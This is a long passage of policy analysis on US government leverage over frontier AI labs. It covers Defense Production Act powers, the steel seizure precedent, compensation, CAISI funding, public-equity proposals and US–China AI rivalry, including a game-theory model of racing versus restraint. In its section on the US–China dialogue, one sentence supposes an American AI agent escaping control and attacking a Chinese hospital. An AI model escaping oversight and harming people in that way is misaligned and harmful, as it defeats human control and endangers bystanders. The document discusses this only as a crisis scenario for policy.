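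The Defense Production Act itself sets one limit. Under Title I, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot get it otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon already buys from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it would have trouble arguing that Claude is scarce.

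President Biden's 2023 order used only the power to collect information. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to report their safety-test results, their training plans and how they protected the models' weights. Republicans called even this overreach. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 probably referred to Title I, which is far more coercive.

The first four rows of this table follow Rozenshtein's analysis, and the last is an inference from the act's history.

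| Demand on a lab | Power under the DPA | How secure is it legally? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report training runs and test results | Title VII | Fairly secure; Biden used it |
| Serve the military first | Title I, priority orders | Secure |
| Supply the existing model without limits on its use | Title I, compelled contracts or allocation | Contested, but the broad wording helps the government |
| Retrain the model so that it stops refusing | Title I, compelled contracts | Weak, because this looks like a new product |
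| Hand over the weights permanently | None that clearly applies | Very weak; the power to requisition property expired in 1953 |

The dispute over the third and fourth demands is about whether Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits counts as a different product. The government could argue that it is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can override this.

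A demand to retrain a model is harder to defend. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts increasingly expect clear language from Congress before they accept that an old law gives officials a vast new power. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, because Congress had not given the government that authority. The law in that case was weaker than the DPA, so the precedent is only suggestive. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, because training a model may count as expression.

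Hegseth dropped the DPA threat within days, so no court has answered these questions. The threat may still have been useful to him. Willfully disobeying a Title I order can bring a year in prison, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency stay. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, who observed that the government can get results through consultation just because it might have the authority.

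Aggressive use of the DPA could also lead Congress not to renew it, and most of its powers would then expire. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in February that using the act against Anthropic would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit is weaker than it looks, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force.

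That bill had not passed when the act came up for renewal. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that by early December the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March. The DPA had also lapsed for some weeks in the autumn of 2025. Agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

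### The steel seizure case

President Truman's seizure of the steel mills is the main precedent on whether a president can take over a company without authorization from Congress. When steelworkers planned to strike in April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's mills. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

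Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown* has become the usual test of presidential power. That power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants during strikes.

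A president who seized an AI lab by decree would probably be in a similar position. Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property expire the year after the steel case, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. But Congress wrote it for factories and mines that supply goods, and a court might not apply it to an AI model running on rented servers.

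Legal limits matter less if Congress is willing to change them. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, assumes that a sufficiently motivated government can always rewrite the rules. That may be true in a war, but in ordinary times a seizure law would need 60 votes in the Senate, where even Sanders's much milder bills have attracted little support.

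### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", which normally means the property's market value. The government would almost certainly have to pay for a lab's secrets as well as its buildings, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. It must also pay when it seizes property temporarily.

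Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion when its shares began trading in November. This table compares that price with other government sums.

| Amount | Compared with Anthropic's market value |
| --- | --- |
| Annual federal spending, roughly $7 trillion | About 3.5 times as much |
| The Senate's defense spending bill for fiscal 2027, $1.072 trillion | 53 percent |
| The Pentagon's request for DPA programs in fiscal 2027, $30.4 billion | 1.5 percent |
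| The most the DPA's own fund may carry over unspent, $750 million | 0.04 percent |

Buying Anthropic would cost almost twice the annual defense bill. If the government borrowed the money at 4 percent, the interest alone would be about $80 billion a year. The government would also have to buy or take the founders' special share, which carries more votes than all the ordinary shares combined. The defense bill's total is from Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), and the two DPA figures are from the Congressional Research Service.

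The government would get a valuable company in return, so its net loss would depend on how much of that value survived. Jhallard's essay describes how coercion could destroy that value. In its scenario, after officials force a lab to retrain its model, employees work more cautiously and document everything to protect themselves. Three or four essential researchers leave, probably starting with safety specialists, whose work the order overrode. Reorganizing the teams delays the next model. The political risk makes investors more reluctant, and the lab struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

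This is a thought experiment, and the one real case so far does not fit its financial part. Anthropic was worth $380 billion during the Pentagon dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Nine months later it was worth more than five times as much, despite a government blacklist and an export suspension. But Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand, and a lab that gave in to such a demand could lose more of its staff.

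Compensation also affects which kind of control a government is likely to choose. Courts rarely award compensation when a rule merely makes a business less profitable, so officials can usually block a release or restrict a lab's customers without paying. A government that wants control but not the profits has a strong financial reason not to take the lab's shares.

### CAISI and the labs it tests

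CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is the government's main source of independent knowledge about frontier models. Its operating budget is $10 million according to the Associated Press and $15 million according to the think tank IFP, which considers it too small for the tasks the administration has assigned. Even $15 million would pay for only about 50 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, with nothing left for computing power.

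Britain's AISI has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Anthropic moved about that many employees into alignment and security work in one reorganization in 2026. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture, an outside evaluator, works out at $200 million a year, which is at least 13 times the entire budget of America's CAISI.

CAISI has better access than its budget suggests, because all the leading American labs have agreed to let it test their models. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI also depends on the labs for other resources, since Anthropic has promised government testers staff and computing power. AISI has more money than CAISI, but neither has the legal power to demand a model.

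Little of CAISI's work on American models reaches the public. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its frontier evaluations again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists on its website an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. It also lists protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments among CAISI's tasks, so CAISI both looks for faults in the labs' products and promotes the labs' interests abroad.

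Both parties have shown interest in giving CAISI more money. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsoring a bill to give it a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Obernolte proposed that amount in an amendment to his bill but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reports. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment.

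### Why dependent regulators defer

A regulator that gets its information from a company tends to accept the company's view of what that information means. An official who doubts a safety claim must ask the company for evidence, and the company decides how quickly to respond and what context to include. If the scheme is voluntary, an official who pushes too hard may lose access. The economist Alfred Kahn, quoted by the R Street Institute, argued in 1971 that being responsible for an industry's performance also leads a commission to gradually see the public's interest as the same as that of the companies it relies on.

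The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei proposed as a model for AI regulation, deferred to Boeing in this way. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing made a flight-control system more powerful late in the design process, and key FAA officials did not understand the change. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide shows that a regulator can block a product even when it relies on the company's data. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative in the United States. Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration, had little evidence beyond Merrell's own data. A drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, but this rule did not apply to incomplete applications. Kelsey repeatedly found Merrell's application incomplete,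 although the company contacted the agency about 50 times. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

Kelsey had no large staff or laboratory to check Merrell's claims, but she could resist the company because missing evidence counted against it. Under the executive order of June 2026, a lab that gives CAISI too little information can still release its model. Shifting the burden of proof to the labs might therefore strengthen CAISI more than doubling its budget would. Ball argues that frontier development is visible enough to the law without a huge increase in the state's capacity, because only a few firms do it.

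The government acted against Fable 5 despite having weak technical expertise, and even though CAISI, by Anthropic's account, thought well of the model's safeguards. A shortage of testers seems to make officials less willing to supervise labs continuously, which requires staff every day, but no less willing to issue an occasional drastic order. CAISI's small budget is probably also partly a result of officials' unwillingness to supervise labs, because an administration that opposed compulsory testing had little reason to build an agency capable of it.

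### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Two weeks earlier Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past investments in China. The government bought 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, about $4 below the market price, which gave it an immediate paper gain of almost $1.9 billion.

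The government paid for its Intel shares with money that Intel was already due to receive, mostly grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip production. The deal gave the government no board seat and no special access to information, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also received a five-year warrant, which is a right to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share. The government can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its contract manufacturing business falls below 51 percent, so the warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories.

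The stake therefore gave the government little formal power over Intel's decisions. Trump had put pressure on Tan before the government owned any shares, and the grants gave him more leverage than the votes did. The frontier labs have no unpaid grants of that size, so for a similar deal the government would have to offer them something else, such as contracts, loan guarantees, electricity or faster permits.

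### Plans for a public share of AI

Trump has proposed that the government take a direct equity stake in AI companies but has not specified how much it would own or how it would use its shares, according to Fortune (2026). His advisers reportedly disagree about the purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors a sovereign wealth fund that would hold the shares for the country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use the shares to finance Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. The R Street Institute cites reports of preliminary talks between officials and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

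Senator Bernie Sanders's plan is much larger and more specific. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act of 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Newsday reports that it would apply to any AI company once its annual AI sales reached $200 million. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, says a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public and press for ones that help it. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from AI.

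The tax avoids the cost of compensation, since the government doesn't pay for what it collects in taxes. Companies would probably argue in court that taking half their stock is really a seizure, or that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Sanders introduced the bill with no official cosponsors.

His office estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, enough for a 5 percent annual dividend of more than $1,000 per person. It also claims that if AI companies lose value, they will bear the losses and the government won't. That is true only in the sense that the government would not have paid for its shares. The fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and the dividend would shrink.

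Some executives support sharing the gains but don't go nearly as far. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman has called for a public wealth fund and that Amodei has suggested taxes on AI companies could pay for a universal basic income. A tax like Amodei's would raise money for the public, but the government would gain no voting rights in the companies.

A March 2026 draft AI bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and prepare options for managing superintelligence, including possible nationalization. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed similar language in 2025. Such a clause would not commit the government to nationalization, but it would give officials a reason to work out in advance how a takeover might happen.

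As supporters of public ownership point out, ordinary regulation can forbid specific acts, but managers still answer to shareholders who profit from moving faster. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. A commission with votes could appoint directors who share that aim and could apply it even to research that no regulator has yet thought to examine.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects that if the government owned part of a lab, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, a question that markets settle through firms' trial and error. He also expects companies to spend more effort on pleasing politicians. His most distinctive concern is speech, because a government that can influence a model's output could influence what millions of people read. He would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply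 to every company.

David Sacks, who advises the Trump administration, makes a similar argument. He warns that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and fears a "Central Government AI" with great power over information and behavior. The administration has taken direct stakes or special shares in a dozen companies in about a year. Thierer and Sacks are most persuasive about stakes that give officials voting rights or a way to apply informal pressure. A public fund that held nonvoting shares and paid out dividends would give officials much less influence over a model's answers.

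### Would an owner regulate less?

A government that owns part of a lab loses money when its own rules reduce the lab's profits. It already loses some through the 21 percent federal tax on corporate profits. If *t* is the tax rate and *s* is the share of the company it owns, the government's part of each dollar of lost profit is:

*t* + *s* × (1 − *t*)

| Kind of stake | Decisions it would change | Government's part of lost profits |
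| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 21% |
| 10 percent, voting with the board | Almost none formally | 29% |
| Golden share without dividends | Those on a fixed list, such as a sale or a plant closure | 21% |
| 50 percent with votes, as Sanders proposes | Directors, and through them releases, research and spending | 61% |
| Full ownership | All of them | 100% |

Suppose a safety rule would cost the labs $100 billion in profits but prevent $120 billion in expected damage to other people, so it is worth imposing. Officials count only $40 billion of that damage, because it is uncertain and may come after they leave office. If the government taxes profits at 21 percent and owns 10 percent of the labs, the rule would cost it $29 billion, and officials would still impose it. With a 50 percent stake, the rule would cost the government $61 billion, and they might not. These numbers are invented,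 but a larger stake strengthens the temptation to reject the rule.

Evidence from other industries supports this. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, found that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke American clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and created a separate nuclear regulator, largely because the commission had been both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

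Annual payments would give politicians another reason to avoid rules that lower the fund's value, because voters would notice when their payments fell. A rule that reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 10 percent would cost each person about $100 a year. Sanders's office cites Alaska's oil fund as a model. When Governor Bill Walker cut that fund's 2016 dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022 during a budget crisis, he became deeply unpopular, and he abandoned his re-election campaign two years later. Norway's fund, which the office also cites, avoids much of this conflict by investing only abroad, in companies that Norway mostly doesn't regulate. An American AI fund would invest in domestic companies that the US government can regulate.

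An independent commission could resist these pressures if its members had long terms and a legal duty to put safety ahead of returns. But whenever they chose safety over returns, they would still be reducing other people's dividends. It would be safer for Congress to leave safety rules to an agency that gains nothing from the fund's performance.

### Forecasts of nationalization

Most published forecasts expect more state involvement without predicting when a government will own a lab. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher wrote that they had seen no credible account of how light regulation could last once AI became strategically important. Jhallard wrote in 2026 that the government was never going to leave the technology entirely in private hands. Neither piece gave a date. Aschenbrenner's June 2024 forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 is more specific but does not require state ownership.

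*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a use of existing law that stops short of nationalization. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the computing power of trailing American labs to the leading one. Those labs would be paid for their chips and keep their shareholders, but they could no longer compete at the frontier.

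## Rivalry with China and the choices of other governments

Fear of falling behind China is one of the main reasons American politicians give for their AI policies, but it leads them to opposite conclusions. Some think winning depends on speed, so the government should leave the labs alone. Others think it depends on keeping American technology from China, which requires officials to know who buys the chips, who works at the labs and who uses the models, and sometimes to stop companies from making profitable sales.

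In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a line that Abiri (2025) quotes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In the same document, OpenAI asked for both relief from state AI laws and export controls aimed at China.

Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation would last, that rules seriously slow companies down, and that arriving first without safeguards makes a country safer. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He disputes the second by citing environmental standards for cars, which he credits with creating Tesla and BYD. The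 car example is weak because emission rules created demand for cleaner cars, while a rule that delays an AI model creates no obvious new customers.

The shrinking gap also fits the case for tighter control. American officials and labs accuse Chinese firms of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. China rejects the accusation, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. If Chinese companies caught up partly by copying, the lead was short because American labs protected their models poorly.

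### A race that neither side wants

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint. Restraint might mean testing a model thoroughly before using it to build the next one. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number is the American result and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
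| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries like joint restraint best, but restraint is the worst choice for a country whose rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Let *p* be the chance, in American eyes, that China will restrain itself:

Restrain: 4*p*

Race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

The United States should restrain itself only if *p*, the probability that China will do the same, is above two thirds. A president who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of Chinese restraint will therefore race. If Chinese leaders have similar doubts, both countries get a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

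Now suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability *d*, early enough for the other to start racing too, so that both get 2. Restraint then makes sense when:

*p* > 2(1 − *d*) / (3 − *d*)

| Chance of catching a cheat | Trust needed for restraint |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% |

Inspection reduces how much two governments need to trust each other to reach an agreement, because it protects the country that keeps its word and reduces what the other can gain by cheating. With a 90 percent chance of detecting cheating, two governments that deeply distrust each other could still agree.

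The result depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. Some officials think the first country with superintelligence would dominate the other, so racing alone might be worth 5 instead of 3. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country will race even if it fully trusts its rival, unless inspectors have more than a one in three chance of catching it. People who disagree about pacing AI often disagree about which of these values is right.

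Large training runs use tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could look for data centers and count the chips in them. They would have more trouble detecting a better algorithm or a run split among many small sites. Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can test them without the developer's permission, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3. But this testing happens only after release, when a race may already be over.

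### The reaction to DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss for any company up to then. Investors worried that AI would need fewer expensive chips. The training cost that alarmed them, under $6 million, covered only the final run of an earlier DeepSeek model and left out research, failed experiments and buying the chips.

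President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day DeepSeek released R1, before the panic on Wall Street, so DeepSeek gave the administration a good argument for a policy it had already chosen. Trump later called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two weeks after that, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

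Other politicians responded with restrictions. Within days, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on most AI trade and research with China. Several federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app from their devices. In April the administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed the decision in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person. Mukherjee (2025) reports in *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* that officials tied the reversal to a deal over rare earth magnets.

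The US government relaxed its rules for American labs while briefly tightening them for trade with China. According to the Cairo Review, a Chinese breakthrough is one of the shocks likely to push Washington toward control of the labs. DeepSeek's R1 model was the clearest example so far, but it did not lead to new controls over any American lab, perhaps because people saw it as a cheap product rather than a weapon.

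### Chip exports in 2026

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. That month, lawmakers omitted a limit on such sales from the annual defense bill, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

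Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. In mid-November the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule to close this loophole (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file reports.

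The rule can apply years after a sale. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the owner of a data center in Malaysia, for example, must get American permission to start renting its chips to a Chinese company. This goes well beyond the usual control over shipments and, like the June order on Fable 5, raises doubt about whether remote access legally counts as an export. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over such access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that the bureau once thought it needed a new law.

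The administration was divided over how hard to press China. The bureau noted in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an unusual way for an agency to present its own work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained of delays at the Commerce Department. Trump, who was about to visit China, told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A model of two countries in a race leaves out these arguments within each government, which help determine whether a country races at all.

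Congress wanted stricter limits. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but insisted that Nvidia had not knowingly broken export law. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers’ customers’ customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). His answer suggests that a treaty based on counting chips would be hard to verify. Nvidia has started requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

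Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized", and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profit first (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill, but no bill on testing AI models had such support. Nvidia bears most of the cost of restricting sales to China. The restrictions don't slow American labs, and may even make their chips cheaper, so legislators can be tough on China without appearing to endanger growth at home.

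### Trump and Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia is not an AI lab, but every leading American lab except Google's depends heavily on its chips, so it is at least as strategic as any of them.

On 17 November Nvidia's chairman announced that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back, but five days later they voted unanimously to bring him back, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Trump had talked to directors and reportedly dialed into a board meeting. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do" (quoted in Boyle, Green and Trentmann, *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*).

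Trump worried that Huang's departure was hurting the stock market and that a Chinese firm might hire him, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026). Trump's financial disclosure also listed Nvidia holdings worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside institutions manage them without his involvement. Huang had given $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom. He testified that he did not think Trump expected anything in return for helping him and that he had not known about Trump's Nvidia holdings, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026).

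If control means making a company do something it otherwise wouldn't have done, this looks like control over the most important decision a board makes. Trump issued no order, so nobody could challenge one in court. He also didn't need Congress, which the presidential historian Tevi Troy, quoted by Boyle and colleagues, gives as a reason to expect more such deals after the midterms. The government could offer an assurance that Huang was not a security risk, which no shareholder could do. Nvidia also depends on the administration for export licences.

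But the board might have reversed itself anyway. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, some employees wanted Huang back, and thousands of people had signed a petition for his return. Trump was also helping an executive who had often influenced him. Trump had once considered breaking up Nvidia but dropped the idea, and he allowed H20 and H200 sales that Huang had lobbied for. The affair shows the two men's closeness as much as the president's power over the company.

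Trump had less success when he wanted a chief executive removed. After he called in August 2025 for Intel's Lip-Bu Tan to resign, Huang and the heads of Microsoft and Dell defended Tan to the president or his aides, according to Semafor's *At Intel and beyond, CEOs find success going direct*. Tan kept his job, and the government accepted shares in the company instead. Informal pressure seems to work best when powerful people inside the company want the same thing. Anthropic's founders, who hold most of its votes, would be harder to pressure than Nvidia's directors.

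### The US–China AI dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They exchanged views on risks, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

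The talks became more frequent in 2026. In September the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi agreed at their summit that month to create a channel for these notifications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November Bessent said he expected the two governments to also share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

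Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not make major military decisions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi asked for more coordination to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump told the same gathering of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. It also reports that negotiators had not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

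In the game, these agreements may raise *p* a little, but they leave *d* close to zero. Neither country can inspect the other's data centers, and a government could break the promise on military decisions without anyone noticing. If an American agent escapes and attacks a Chinese hospital, though, a quick warning through the incident channel could keep Chinese leaders from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The Cairo Review expected the dialogue to help more with such crises than with arms control.

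Both governments also avoided the subjects that would test their willingness to slow down. The Americans kept export controls out of the September AI talks, and China's foreign ministry dismissed as "fear-mongering" American executives' calls to pace AI development. Bessent had recently warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won the race. A Chinese official who took him literally would assume that the United States was playing the version of the game in which the winner gets 5.

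Each government also draws alarming conclusions from how the other treats its own AI companies. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let private safety commitments constrain it. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively state labs. When one government tightens control over its labs, it can therefore make the other more likely to race, even if officials intend the control as a safety measure.

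### How China steers its AI companies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private, but the state influences them throughout a model's life, including which chips they train on. It also influences where their engineers can go on holiday.

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public. Under official technical standards from 2024, developers should test their models with at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones, some of them about politics and history. The second requirement stops companies from blocking every sensitive subject. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The Chinese government has a formal power over releases that the US government lacked in 2026, although Chinese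 officials have used it mostly to control content.

Officials can also reward cooperation with access to computing power. State-owned enterprises are building large computing centers, and the latest five-year plan calls for government purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor and distribute capacity. American export rules probably strengthen this form of control, because a Chinese lab that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia depends more on computing power at home, where the government influences who gets it.

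The Communist Party has its own channels inside companies. Any firm with three or more party members is supposed to have a party organization, and executives can ask it what Beijing expects. The state also holds "golden shares" in a few companies, including ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops some of China's most widely used AI models. In 2021 a government-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The US government got no board seat for its far larger stake in Intel.

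In 2026 China began requiring leading AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before traveling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Beijing already had such rules for nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. By September officials had extended the travel rules to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, and separate rules on exit bans came into force that month (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the travel rules cover. The rules may backfire, since ambitious engineers now have a reason to leave China before they become important enough to need permission.

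Manus, an AI agent startup of Chinese origin, moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta bought it for more than $2 billion in December 2025, but the move did not free it from Chinese control. In March 2026 Chinese authorities barred two of its founders from leaving China. The state planning agency then ordered the companies to cancel the completed deal, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that regulators claimed authority because engineers in Beijing and Wuhan had built the technology. Beijing also reportedly started requiring approval for American investment in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance.

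Manus became independent of Meta again in August, after China ordered their $2bn deal reversed (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)). The Chinese government wanted to decide who could own the company, much as the Dutch government did with Nexperia. Beijing did not take Manus for itself or tell it what to build.

### Ant, Alibaba and the later easing

Chinese officials had already shown how harshly they could treat a private technology company. In October 2020 Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise roughly $37 billion in the world's largest share sale. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

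In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power and ordered Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. The state did not nationalize either company. It had reasons to act besides Ma's speech, because Ant arranged huge numbers of loans while banks carried most of the risk. But because the crackdown came so soon after the speech, other entrepreneurs concluded that public criticism was dangerous.

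Alibaba lost more than two thirds of its market value between October 2020 and late 2022, as the regulatory campaign spread to online tutoring, games and ride-hailing. By then, Covid lockdowns and a property slump were also hurting the Chinese economy, and the government needed private companies to invest. Regulators ended their case against Ant with a final fine in July 2023. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's success, Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders and shook his hand. Within days, Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan of spending on AI and cloud computing.

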